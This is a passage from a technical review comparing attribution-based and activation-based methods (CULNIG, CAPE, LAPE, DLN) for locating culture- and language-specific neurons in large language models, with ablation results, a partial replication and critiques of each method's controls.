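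In practice, the weighting in the first step makes the subtraction less clean. A model is less likely to pick the right option without the question. If the average probabilities are 0.7 with the question and 0.3 without it, the format neuron's difference is 0.035 − 0.015 = 0.020, and the knowledge neuron's is about 0.013. The format neuron would remain after the subtraction and outrank the knowledge neuron. But CountryRC is also a multiple-choice test, so its filter would probably remove the format neuron.

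Yamamoto and colleagues chose the weighting because a confident correct answer should be more informative. This helps with lucky guesses, which *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) warns mislead attribution. A model guessing at random among four options is right a quarter of the time. But saturation partly defeats the purpose of the weighting. For a neuron that adds a fixed small amount to the correct answer's logit, the weighted score is proportional to $P^2(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability the model assigns to that answer. The score peaks when $P$ is about 67%, and at 99% it is about a fifteenth as large.

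### Results for culture in general

The table shows accuracy in percent before and after masking the culture-general neurons. The numbers in brackets are averages over ten random masks of the same size. CommonsenseQA tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions. In QNLI, the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Guessing would give 25% on BLEnD, 20% on CommonsenseQA and 50% on QNLI.

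| Model | Neurons masked | BLEnD | CommonsenseQA | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12b | 8,087 | 64.22 → 37.93 (63.57) | 79.71 → 75.10 (79.18) | 75.37 → 72.77 (75.46) |
| Gemma-3-27b | 14,273 | 61.37 → 39.96 (62.17) | 80.88 → 79.32 (78.40) | 91.43 → 90.81 (87.56) |
| Qwen3-14B | 7,340 | 65.96 → 35.84 (65.47) | 81.76 → 75.23 (80.86) | 71.31 → 76.20 (71.49) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,268 | 60.18 → 32.19 (57.75) | 76.74 → 51.97 (72.84) | 64.43 → 48.64 (55.78) |
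| phi-4 | 7,447 | 63.89 → 35.05 (63.29) | 80.43 → 70.60 (78.89) | 89.15 → 85.84 (86.98) |
| Falcon3-10B | 9,282 | 57.98 → 35.47 (57.64) | 79.73 → 71.85 (78.89) | 74.57 → 70.30 (74.17) |

BLEnD accuracy fell by 21 to 30 points in every model, although the masks contain less than 1% of the neurons. Accuracy on QNLI in Gemma-3-12b fell by 2.6 points, well within the variation between random masks. Yamamoto and colleagues point out that some of the drop on CommonsenseQA may come from questions that involve culture or geography. One asks in which island country ferrets are popular (Great Britain).

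Llama is the exception. It lost 25 points on CommonsenseQA and fell to chance on QNLI, so the neurons selected in it are not specific to culture. In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), suppressing bias neurons chosen with a different attribution score also hurt Llama-3.1-8B more than the Gemma and Olmo models, lowering its score on multilingual knowledge tests by 10.29 points. Llama may be easier to disrupt in general, since random masks also lowered its scores more than those of most other models.

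The neurons also affected performance on other tests of culture. In Gemma-3-12b, accuracy fell from 78% to 62% on CulturalBench, a set of questions about 45 countries, and from 59% to 52% on NormAd, which asks whether someone's behaviour is acceptable in a given country.

The effect was smaller when the models wrote short answers in the local language instead of choosing from English options. Gemma-3-12b's short-answer accuracy fell by about a sixth, from 51% to 43%, while on the multiple-choice questions it lost two thirds of its margin over guessing. Four of the other models had a similar gap between the two formats, and Llama lost about half of its correct short answers.

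Format neurons can't easily explain this difference in Gemma, because scores on the other multiple-choice tests barely fell. The model may use partly different neurons in other languages, or short-answer questions may be easier because naming something common everywhere can be correct. Either way, the headline drops of up to 30 points overstate how much cultural knowledge the models lost.

Yamamoto and colleagues chose the size of the masks based on Gemma-3-12b's performance on several of the benchmarks used in the evaluation. This probably makes Gemma's results look slightly better, but the other five models are a fair test of the choice. Doubling the share of masked MLP neurons from 1% to 2% lowered Gemma's scores by only a further 1.5 points on BLEnD and 4.1 on QNLI, so the additional neurons were mostly not specific to culture.

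The selected neurons also depend on the benchmark. When Yamamoto and colleagues ran CULNIG on half of NormAd instead of BLEnD, it selected 7,989 neurons, of which 1,347 were in the original set. That is far more than the roughly 57 expected by chance, but more than four fifths of each set is unmatched. Masking the NormAd neurons lowered BLEnD accuracy to 47%, while masking the original neurons lowered it to 38%.

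### How strict is the comparison between countries?

To find country-specific neurons, CULNIG takes each neuron's score for a given country, subtracts the neuron's average score over the 16 countries and regions, and divides by the standard deviation. It drops neurons with a resulting z-score below 0.5, because they probably contribute to several cultures.

This threshold is very lenient. If a neuron has the same high score for $k$ of the 16 and the same low score for the rest, its z-score for each of the $k$ is

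$$z = \sqrt{\frac{16-k}{k}}$$

A neuron that contributes to only one of the 16 countries has a z-score of 3.87 for that country. A neuron that contributes equally to 12 of them has a z-score of 0.58 for each, yet it can still be classified as specific to each of the 12. Under ConAct, the same pattern would give a margin of zero.

The filtering also appears to be mild in some models. The top 0.3% in Gemma-3-12b is about 3,390 neurons, and 3,041 of them remain in the mask for the USA after the reading filter and the z-score. But in Llama, 60% to 82% of the candidates drop out.

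### Which countries suffer

Yamamoto and colleagues masked the neurons for eight countries and ranked all 16 test cultures by how much accuracy fell. A rank of 1 means the largest drop. The table gives averages over the six models:

| Mask | Rank of its own country | Most affected other culture |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.00 | Spain (3.67) |
| South Korea | 1.00 | China (4.33) |
| Indonesia | 1.17 | West Java (2.00) |
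| Mexico | 1.17 | Spain (3.83) |
| UK | 1.17 | Spain (3.17) |
| USA | 1.67 | UK (5.67) |
| Spain | 2.00 | UK (3.17) |
| Iran | 3.50 | Indonesia (4.00) |

Each mask affected its own country most on average. With 16 cultures, this would be very unlikely if the neurons had no connection to the country. But the ranks don't show how large the drops were, so they can't be compared with the self-cross gaps of ConAct and MAD.

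Damage also spread to other countries. Yamamoto and colleagues interpret this as shared knowledge between related cultures, and point to Mexico and Spain, which share a language and a history. Spain ranks second under Mexico's mask, and Mexico ranks third under Spain's (4.33). In their comparison by region, the other European countries have an average rank of 5.4 under the UK mask, compared with 9.5 for cultures elsewhere. Under Indonesia's mask, the rest of Asia and the other regions are nearly tied, at 8.97 and 9.00.

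Some of the apparent spillover has little to do with relatedness. Spain is also the most affected other country under China's mask, and its average rank under the seven masks for other countries is 5.8, compared with about 9 if nothing distinguished the countries. Spain's questions seem easy to disrupt, perhaps because the models only narrowly get many of them right. Ethiopia, by contrast, has an average rank of about 13 under all eight masks.

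A fairer test compares each culture's rank under a related culture's mask with its usual rank. West Java, which is part of Indonesia, ranks 2.0 under the Indonesian mask and 8.5 on average under the others. North Korea ranks 6.5 under South Korea's mask and 11.7 under the others. Mexico ranks 4.3 under Spain's mask and 8.6 under the others. In all three cases, the related cultures do seem to share neurons. The effect of Mexico's mask on Spain is weaker evidence of sharing, because the masks for China and the UK affected Spain at least as much.

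Some masks weren't specific to one culture. In Llama, removing the Indonesian neurons lowered BLEnD accuracy for every culture, even though these neurons had passed the subtraction, the reading filter and the z-score. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that they may instead be involved in the benchmark task. On NormAd, the country masks showed no clear pattern in any model, so they may have little to do with etiquette or values.

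### What happens without the controls

Yamamoto and colleagues repeated the search for culture-general neurons without the CountryRC filter and tested the masked models on held-out problems from the same reading task. Every unmasked model answers all of these problems correctly.

| Model | Accuracy with the filter | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12b | 100% | 99.75% |
| Gemma-3-27b | 100% | 100% |
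| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 0% |
| phi-4 | 100% | 0.13% |
| Falcon3-10B | 99.62% | 98.25% |

The filter made little difference in four models, but without it Llama and phi-4 lost the ability to do the task at all. The neurons responsible are the ones the filter removed from each model's mask. Judging by the stated thresholds, there were only about 335 of these in phi-4 and about 710 in Llama.

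Scores near zero suggest that the models no longer gave valid answers, so the few hundred removed neurons probably include some that are essential for answering in the right format. Yamamoto and colleagues describe the neurons as superficial ones that respond to country names. That can't fully explain the scores, because a model that couldn't process the country names would still get about a quarter of the problems right by guessing.

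They tested the other control, the items without questions, on Gemma-3-12b only:

| Mask | Neurons | BLEnD | CulturalBench | CommonsenseQA | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64.22 | 78.08 | 79.71 | 75.37 |
| With subtraction | 8,087 | 37.93 | 62.00 | 75.10 | 72.77 |
| Without subtraction | 6,494 | 39.65 | 61.57 | 70.13 | 67.49 |

Subtraction hardly changes how much masking lowers performance on cultural questions, but it reduces the drop on CommonsenseQA from 9.6 points to 4.6 and the drop on QNLI from 7.9 to 2.6, even though the mask contains more neurons.

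The two controls also overlap, because the subtraction already eliminates most of the neurons that the reading filter would remove. Gemma's mask has about 8,160 neurons before the reading filter. The filter removes about 1,670 of them if there is no subtraction, but only about 70 if the subtraction comes first.

Deleting the question removes the need to understand a question as well as the need for cultural knowledge, so neurons for ordinary comprehension could remain after the subtraction. The reading task removes some of these neurons, but its passages are very easy, so it may miss others. A closer control might ask a non-cultural question about the same options, such as which of the four snacks contains the most sugar.

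Zou, Jiao and Hu (2026), in *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, object more generally that individual neurons mix cultural knowledge with responses to particular words. CULNIG's controls partly address this objection, because the reading task includes the country names and the items without questions include the words in the options, but they don't control for other words in the questions.

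### The largest token score works better than the average

A neuron has a separate attribution score at each token, and CULNIG ranks neurons by the largest. Masking the top neurons reduces accuracy much less if they are ranked by their mean score instead. In Gemma-3-12b, it lowered BLEnD accuracy from 64.22% to 37.93% with the largest score, but only to 59.50% with the mean. Masking neurons ranked by a third score, which multiplies each neuron's weights by their gradients, lowered it only to 56.54%.

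Yamamoto and colleagues think averaging obscures the few tokens that carry cultural information. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) describes another method, CGVST, that uses the same idea by looking for task-specific neurons at a few pivotal tokens.

The result is still surprising, because the mean follows the derivation more closely. A mask zeroes a neuron at every token, and the first-order estimate of its effect is the sum of the token scores. For questions of similar length, the sum and the mean give the same ranking. The weight-based version also amounts to a sum over tokens. The maximum estimates the effect of zeroing the neuron only at its most helpful token.

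The mean's failure is more likely due to errors added by tokens where the neuron has no effect than to dilution alone. If a neuron has a real effect of 0.05 at one token and zero at all the others, then without errors its mean would be small, but so would every other neuron's, and it would still rank high. But if each of 60 tokens adds a random error of about 0.01, the sum is off by about 0.08, which is more than the real effect. Positive and negative scores can also cancel.

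The maximum therefore seems useful for choosing neurons but not accurate as an estimate of what removing them would do. Zeroing a few hundred neurons one at a time and comparing the effects with both scores would show which score is more accurate. Yamamoto and colleagues compared the two only on Gemma-3-12b, so the results may differ on other models.

### What the score and the controls each add

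Chen, Dejl and Toni (2024), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, also tested attribution with and without filtering. They used integrated gradients to find neurons in Llama-2-7B for questions on six school subjects and in six languages. They then lowered the scores of neurons that appeared in the lists for many questions and removed the most common ones, some of which promoted option letters and others words such as "and" or "the".

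They measured selectivity with a damage ratio based on the probability of the correct answer, where 1 means no selectivity. These are the ratios for suppressing the neurons:

| Method | School subjects | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Most active neurons | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Earlier attribution method, no filtering | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Attribution, common neurons removed | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Attribution, frequent neurons marked down | 1.8 | 8.5 |
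| Attribution, both filters | 5.6 | 36.0 |

For school subjects, unfiltered attribution was no more selective than choosing the most active neurons. Large ratios need caution, but the two filters together clearly work much better than either does alone.

Attribution finds neurons that the model relies on for its answers, which explains why masking CULNIG's neurons does much more damage than masking random ones. Whether the damage is specific to culture depends mostly on what the method subtracts or filters out. CULNIG's controls separate culture from other abilities fairly well in most models, but it compares countries much less strictly than ConAct does. Ranking neurons by the gap in attribution between their top country and the runner-up would combine the strengths of the two methods.

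## Do activation-based and causal methods find the same neurons?

Activation-based and causal methods probably find different neurons, at least for culture. In the most direct comparison, Yamamoto and colleagues used two methods to look for neurons specific to Chinese culture in Gemma-3-12b-it. Their own attribution method, CULNIG, selected 2,667 neurons, mainly in shallow to middle layers. An activation-based method called CAPE selected 2,462, mainly in deeper layers. Switching off CULNIG's neurons lowered the model's score on English questions about China, but switching off CAPE's made no significant difference. Yamamoto and colleagues do not report how many neurons the two sets share. Two random sets of these sizes would share fewer than ten, and the real overlap is probably small too, since the sets are concentrated in different layers.

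CAPE's neurons may still affect the model's output. CAPE finds neurons using running text in six languages, while CULNIG uses English quiz questions, so some of the disagreement may come from the difference in text.

### Culture minus language

In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Namazifard and Galke (2025) developed CAPE to separate neurons for a culture from neurons for its language. They combined 69 existing datasets into MUREL, a collection of 85.2 million tokens from six cultures: Danish, German, English-speaking, Persian, Russian and Chinese. It includes proverbs, fairy tales, dialects and surveys of values, whose questions they turned into statements such as the German for "Family is important in my life".

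CAPE has three steps:

1. It applies LAPE, the entropy score, to 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language. The 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy are the language neurons.
2. It applies the same score to 10 million tokens of MUREL per culture, which gives the culture neurons.
3. It removes from each culture's set every neuron that is also in the set for that culture's language.

Namazifard and Galke applied this to Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained after the third step, and they call these "pure" culture neurons.

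Namazifard and Galke tested each set of neurons by switching it off and measuring perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, on 100,000 fresh tokens per culture. Switching off a culture's neurons raised perplexity mostly on that culture's texts, and switching off random sets of the same size had almost no effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, the pure neurons alone accounted for about 76% of the increase. Namazifard and Galke conclude that models store much of their cultural knowledge in neurons that are largely independent of language.

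The test can't establish this, because each culture's texts are in a different language. Switching off a neuron for German word endings would also raise perplexity on the German texts but not on the Chinese ones. The subtraction removes such a neuron only if it is among the most selective 1% on Wikipedia. A neuron that responds to informal German might not be, since encyclopaedia articles contain little dialogue, and it would then be misclassified as a pure culture neuron.

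They also found no pure neuron common to all six cultures. The entropy score almost guarantees this result, because it filters out neurons that fire equally often for every culture, but they take it as a sign that cultural representations are highly specific.

The results for Qwen may cover less than a fifth of its MLP neurons. Namazifard and Galke list 100,352 neurons for the model, or 3,584 per layer, which is the length of its token vectors, but its MLP blocks have 18,944 neurons per layer.

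### A replication that partly failed

Yamamoto and colleagues repeated the procedure on Gemma-3-12b-it with the original code. These are the neurons they found:

| | Danish | German | English | Persian | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language neurons | 914 | 1,087 | 773 | 1,115 | 1,157 | 2,440 |
| Culture neurons | 412 | 477 | 1,059 | 718 | 810 | 3,897 |
| Left after subtraction | 60 | 80 | 644 | 264 | 221 | 2,462 |
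| Share left | 15% | 17% | 61% | 37% | 27% | 63% |

They emphasise how few Danish and German neurons remained, and conclude that the method failed to separate culture from language. Over all six cultures, however, 51% of the neurons remained, close to the original 56.7%. Two thirds of those were Chinese.

The ablations are stronger evidence against CAPE. Switching off the language neurons or the full culture sets raised perplexity most on the matching texts, as in the original study, but switching off the pure sets had little effect. This is unsurprising for the Danish pure set, which has only 60 neurons, less than 0.01% of the model's MLP neurons. But the Chinese pure set is almost as large as CULNIG's, so size does not explain its result well.

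Removing any one of the sets did not significantly change scores on three benchmarks of cultural questions, all asked in English. Yamamoto and colleagues suspect that most of the culture neurons are really language neurons. That would explain why removing them affects how the model handles Danish or Chinese text but not how it answers English questions about Denmark or China.

Differences between the two studies might explain CAPE's poor results. Namazifard and Galke used the base version of Gemma, which has only learned to predict text, while Yamamoto and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version. Settings such as input length may also have differed. The difference between perplexity and accuracy on questions could explain why the neurons had no effect on the benchmarks, but not why the pure sets had a weak effect on perplexity, which both studies measured.

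The two runs may have differed even before the subtraction. Namazifard and Galke report that Persian and Danish generally have more culture neurons than English, but in the replication English has more than either. Repeating CAPE on the base version would show how much the tuning matters. This would take little compute, since the original experiments on all four models took at most 280 GPU hours.

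### How to tell culture from language

A better design varies language and culture separately. Suppose a neuron has these firing probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| | About China | About the USA |
|---|---|---|
| In Chinese | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| In English | 0.08 | 0.05 |

CAPE compares Chinese texts from China with English texts from English-speaking countries, so it would measure firing probabilities of roughly 0.40 and 0.05 and select the neuron for Chinese culture. But the full table shows that the neuron responds to the language. Changing from English to Chinese raises its firing probability by 0.31 on average, while changing the subject from the USA to China raises it by only 0.04.

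*Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (Ying, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of 9,500 questions designed this way. They cover everyday life in the USA and six other places, in both English and the local language. On questions about China, eight models scored an average of 8.8 points higher in Chinese than in English. Scores were 15.7 points higher in the local language for Indonesia, but almost the same in both languages for Iran.

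Ying and colleagues recorded the five most active neurons per layer as Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B answered questions. For a question in Chinese, for example, they calculated the share of these neurons that were not among the most active for its English version. This share was usually higher when the question was about the language's own culture. Where a model did no better in the local language, such as Qwen in Persian, the share was lower instead. Spanish was an exception, perhaps because it resembles English. These results are correlations, since they did not switch off the language-specialised neurons separately.

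The result suggests that CAPE's subtraction can also wrongly discard culture neurons. Danish Wikipedia presumably has more about Denmark than Chinese Wikipedia does, so LAPE may label some neurons for Danish culture as neurons for the Danish language, and CAPE would then remove them.

### Neurons for a script

Some neurons that LAPE assigns to a language seem to respond mainly to its script. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* compares the neurons LAPE finds for the same sentences in their normal script and in Latin letters. The overlap between the two sets was typically below 0.3 on the Jaccard index, although most neurons should have appeared in both if they represented, for example, Hindi as a language. The neurons for romanized text also barely overlapped with those for English.

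The pattern probably doesn't arise because the models can't understand romanized text, since it persisted in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters that could translate such text reasonably well. Shuffling the words of each sentence, which destroys much of the grammar, changed the neuron sets much less than romanization did. For Chinese, Japanese, Thai and other languages with distinctive scripts, the overlap between the sets for normal and shuffled text often exceeded 0.7.

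The neurons that LAPE selected on both normal and shuffled text also affected prediction the most. Switching them off in Llama-3.2-1B multiplied perplexity on Hindi by 2.79, compared with 1.06 for random neurons and 1.08 for neurons selected only on normal text.

Perplexity can mislead in such tests. When the researchers set the neurons specific to Hindi in its own script to their average values for English, perplexity on Hindi fell to 31% of its normal level. The model had switched to writing fluent English, so the lower perplexity didn't mean it had improved at Hindi.

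CAPE's six languages use four scripts, so some of the neurons it identifies as culture neurons could be responding to script instead. The replication's counts support this only partly. Chinese has by far the most culture neurons, but Russian and Persian, which also use non-Latin scripts, have fewer than English. CULNIG avoids this problem because all of its questions are in English.

### Where the neurons are

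The studies disagree about which layers contain the neurons:

| Neurons | Basis of the score | Main location |
|---|---|---|
| Language (LAPE) | firing | early and late layers |
| Culture (CAPE) | firing | upper layers, plus the lowest ones in Llama-2 |
| Culture (CULNIG) | largest attribution at any token | shallow to middle layers |
| Culture (CULNIG variant) | average attribution over tokens | very shallow and very deep layers |

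The vision-language study by Zhao and colleagues doesn't settle whether activation-based and causal methods find the same neurons. Its culture neurons cluster in certain decoder layers, which vary by model.

The neurons that CULNIG identifies are quite concentrated in a few layers. In Gemma-3-12b-it, which has 48 layers, 48% of the neurons for culture in general are in the MLP blocks of seven layers between layers 7 and 14. Yamamoto and colleagues found a similar pattern in all six of their models.

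They also tested the location by fine-tuning Gemma on two language tasks unrelated to culture, updating only about 10% of its parameters. Scores on cultural questions fell when the updated parameters were in the blocks with the most culture neurons, but hardly changed when they were in blocks without any. This is weaker support than it seems, because the first group consisted of MLP blocks in shallow to middle layers and the second mostly of attention blocks and very deep layers, so training the first group might harm other kinds of knowledge just as much. At a lower learning rate, neither choice had much effect on the cultural scores.

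Instruction tuning can't explain why CAPE and CULNIG give different results, because the results still differ when both methods run on the same tuned model. CAPE's neurons were also in the upper layers of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Tuning could still affect which layers contain selective neurons. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) reports that in tuned models, language-selective neurons are mainly in the final layers instead of at both ends of the network.

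The perplexity and multiple-choice tests may depend on neurons in different parts of the model. To predict a Danish text, a model has to produce the right Danish word at every step, which probably depends on neurons near the output. Answering a multiple-choice question about Denmark requires it to retrieve a fact and then output a single letter. CAPE's neurons could therefore matter a lot for perplexity without containing any facts about Denmark.

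The layers where attribution finds neurons also depend on the concept. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* used attribution to find language neurons in a task about antonyms. These neurons were spread throughout the model, and the ones that best separated Arabic from other languages were in late layers, so attribution doesn't always lead to shallow and middle layers. The paper found no single neuron that controlled the output language.

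### Does averaging over tokens explain the disagreement?

Averaging over tokens may explain some of the difference in which layers the methods select. When Yamamoto and colleagues ranked neurons by their average attribution instead of their largest (last row of the table), the selected neurons moved to very shallow and very deep layers, closer to where LAPE and CAPE find theirs. The weight-based score had the same effect. Firing probability, which LAPE and CAPE use, is also an average over tokens.

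A plausible reason is that language affects every word of a text, while a cultural fact may matter at only one or two. Gemma's highest-scoring neuron for culture in general, which is in an attention block, made a positive contribution on only 29% of the questions. The top neuron for Iran did so on 38% of the questions about Iran. If a neuron fires on 38% of the questions, and at only one token out of 40 in each, its firing probability is below 1%. LAPE's activity filter would remove it before the ranking, however important it is at that token.

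But neurons in similar locations aren't necessarily the same neurons. Switching off the neurons with the highest average attribution barely affected any benchmark, so their positions may partly reflect noise. It would help to measure how much those neurons overlap with CAPE's, and to see what CAPE finds when it counts only tokens that carry cultural content, such as the name of a dish.

Activation and attribution also give different results at a single token, so averaging can't be the whole explanation. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) selects the top five neurons per layer at the position where the model makes its prediction, then looks for recurring groups of neurons. Every score that used gradients gave substantially better coverage than the three that used only activation. The best score, which multiplied activation by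 gradient, reached 9.94% coverage.

*CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) makes the same distinction for language neurons, between those that respond more to a language and those the model needs for that language. Le and Li selected neurons by their relevance to the model's output in English, Chinese and Vietnamese, and report that this isolates language-specific neurons more precisely than activation does. Switching off the neurons for one language mostly, but not completely, preserved performance in the other languages.

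### Information that a model has but doesn't use

*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) compares what is readable inside a model with the model's output. The paper lists who fills each of 27 mythological roles, such as the supreme sky god, in ten cultures, and then tests 18 models.

First, they gave each model a sentence with a figure's name and role but not the culture, and trained a simple classifier to identify the culture from the model's internal vectors. At the best layer, the classifier was right 61% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, but a classifier that used only the letters of the name reached 60%. When asked to name a figure from its culture and role, such as the Finnish sky god, the models were right only 9% to 43% of the time.

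Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models represent the cultures but suppress the right name when they answer. This conclusion is too strong, because the classifier and the question test different abilities. The classifier works from the name, so the model only has to recognise that Zeus is Greek. To answer the question, the model has to recall the name from the role, which is also harder for people. When the models chose among ten names, their average accuracy rose from 26% to 67%, which poor recall would explain as well as suppression would.

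The culture was easiest to read in early layers in the Gemma family, middle layers in Yi and late layers in some other models. The causal effect was strongest in late layers in almost all the models, at a median depth of 89% of the network. Chelombitko and colleagues measured this effect by replacing a model's internal vector for a question about one culture with the vector for another culture's question, then checking whether the model now preferred the other culture's name.

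The test favours late layers by design, so this result is not good evidence for CAPE's upper layers over CULNIG's middle ones. Just before the output, the vector contains nearly all the information that determines the answer, so replacing it replaces the answer even if a neuron in layer 12 supplied the fact.

The models' answers also depended on the language of the question. Whether a model answered correctly had a correlation of 0.57 between different wordings in one language, but only 0.29 between English and the local language. Neurons that CAPE finds in Chinese text might therefore matter for Chinese questions about China even though they don't matter for English ones, but Yamamoto and colleagues tested CAPE's neurons only on English questions.

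### Attention heads that link customs to peoples

Language models use cultural knowledge partly through attention heads, the parallel units of an attention block. In *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, Floro and Benedetto (2026) studied questions such as whether a festival should choose a Chinese or a white American presenter to speak on feng shui, or whether either would do. The benchmark counts the Chinese presenter as the right answer, which is debatable, but the experiment doesn't depend on that judgment. They compared each question with a version in which neither person had a link to the custom, and measured how much the link moved the model away from answering "either".

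They tested the base and tuned versions of four models. In each, two or three heads in layers 7 to 16 contributed to this effect. Blocking these heads' attention from the related identity to the custom weakened the effect by 9% to 23%. None of 400 random selections of heads from the same layers weakened it as much when blocked.

The models had learned much more about the link between customs and identities than they used in the decision task. When Floro and Benedetto asked directly which identity was most associated with the custom, the link changed the models' preferences 3.3 to 6 times as much as it did in that task. The tuned Gemma-2-9B chose the related identity in 89% of the direct questions but only 26% of the decisions.

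The heads are involved in retrieving knowledge as well as using it. Blocking them also weakened the effect on the direct questions, by 5% to 42%. MLP neurons contribute too. In three of the four tuned models, removing a selected group of these neurons together with the heads had 1.4 to 1.7 times as much effect on which identity the model favoured as removing the heads alone.

These heads are 20% to 38% of the way through the model's layers, which overlaps with the region where CULNIG finds most of its neurons in Gemma. The same heads mattered in both the base and tuned versions of each model, although the effect of the link was much weaker in the base versions. This makes it a little less likely that tuning alone explains CAPE's failed replication, but the evidence is indirect because CAPE doesn't examine attention heads.

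Attribution can also miss a neuron that supplies a fact if the model doesn't use that fact in the task being tested. For example, a model might answer correctly that feng shui is Chinese but not use this fact when it chooses a presenter. A neuron that supplies the fact can then score high on the direct question and near zero on the decision.

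## What is lost by counting only whether a neuron fires?

Firing probability treats activations of 0.01 and 3 the same, and it ignores all differences below zero. Suppose one neuron's activation is always between 0.2 and 0.8 on French text and between 1.5 and 2.5 on Spanish text. A single activation can tell the two languages apart, but the neuron fires on every token of both, so LAPE gives it the worst possible entropy, and MAD and ConAct give it a score of zero. A second neuron stays between −0.25 and −0.15 on Japanese text and between −0.10 and −0.01 on French text. It separates the languages just as well but never fires, so no score based on firing can select it.

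The strength of an activation seems to matter. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations in the top or bottom 3% of its range. If a quarter of Qwen's activations are positive, as in Llama-3.1-8B, at least two thirds of the firings that LAPE would count were among those removed.

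Negative activations can matter even though SiLU never outputs less than about −0.28. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) set only the negative gate values to zero in the 1% of neurons per layer whose values were distributed most unusually. This does not directly change how often those neurons fire, but it made three models much worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, doing the same to the 40% of neurons with the most ordinary distributions raised perplexity about as much but left grammar largely intact.

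### Comparing whole distributions

Since 2024, the year LAPE appeared, some researchers have used activation values instead of counts. *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) averaged each neuron's activation over a sentence and measured how well the average identified the sentence's language. It kept both the highest- and lowest-scoring neurons, because a neuron that is reliably less active in one language also identifies that language. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) objected that this method doesn't specify how many neurons to take from each end of the ranking, and replaced the score with a correlation ratio, which is high for both kinds of neuron.

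A method from September 2026 goes further and compares the full range of activations. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* calls it DLN, and it has four steps:

1. Run the model on 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia in each language. For each neuron $n$ and language $c$, make a histogram of the gate outputs, which approximates their distribution $p_n^{(c)}(v)$.
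2. For every pair of languages, compute the area that the two distributions share. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they never coincide:

$$S_n(c,c') = \int \min\big(p_n^{(c)}(v),\, p_n^{(c')}(v)\big)\,dv$$

3. Split the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other is as small as possible.
4. Keep the neuron if that largest overlap is below a threshold, and assign it to the languages in the smaller group.

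The example below uses three bins and three languages. Each number is the share of a language's tokens on which the neuron's activation falls in that bin:

| Activation | French | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

The overlap of French and Spanish is the sum of the smaller number in each row, which is 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.30. English and Spanish overlap by 0.35, and French and English by 0.90. If Spanish is separated from the other two, the largest overlap between the two groups is 0.35. Either of the other splits separates French from English, so the largest overlap is 0.90. In Llama-3.1-8B the threshold was about 0.40, so DLN would keep this neuron and assign it to Spanish.

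The real histograms have 400 bins, but any number from 50 to 800 selects almost the same neurons. Several other measures of how well two distributions separate also gave similar results. Measures that grow with the raw distance between activations roughly halved selectivity, because they gave higher scores to neurons whose activations vary a lot in general. A language neuron is therefore one whose activations for different languages are far apart relative to the neuron's usual variation.

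### Results on seven languages

The researchers compared DLN with LAPE and with a newer variant of LAPE that also rewards a high firing probability in at least one language. To test a language's neurons, they replaced each neuron's activation with its average over the other languages. For DLN and LAPE, they also tried setting the activations to zero. The table shows how much each intervention raised Llama-3.1-8B's prediction error on Wikipedia text in the target language. A rise of 1 means that the model gives the correct token, on average, a little over a third of its former probability.

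| Language | Neurons: LAPE | Neurons: DLN | Zeroed: LAPE | Zeroed: DLN | Averaged: LAPE | Averaged: DLN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 188 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.004 | 1.466 |
| Chinese | 715 | 27 | 0.280 | 0.006 | 0.332 | 0.009 |
| French | 822 | 780 | 0.121 | 0.297 | 0.141 | 1.208 |
| Spanish | 619 | 616 | 0.066 | 0.165 | 0.075 | 1.843 |
| Indonesian | 1,057 | 915 | 0.239 | 0.419 | 0.336 | 0.605 |
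| Vietnamese | 442 | 199 | 0.406 | 0.881 | 0.918 | 1.662 |
| Japanese | 871 | 247 | 1.724 | 0.834 | 2.169 | 1.596 |
| Mean | 655 | 425 | 0.406 | 0.373 | 0.568 | 1.198 |

When activations were replaced with averages, DLN's neurons did 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to the target language as LAPE's, and 5.4 times as much on a second set of texts. When activations were set to zero, the ratio in the table was only 2.4, and LAPE's larger sets did slightly more damage in total. DLN's neurons in Llama still have a larger effect per neuron, but about half of the advantage measured with averages depends on the replacement value.

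The advantage also depends on the model. In Qwen3-4B, where the two methods selected sets of fairly similar size, intervening on DLN's neurons raised the error by an average of 1.85, compared with 1.61 for LAPE's. Zeroing the neurons instead raised it by 1.43 for DLN and 1.38 for LAPE.

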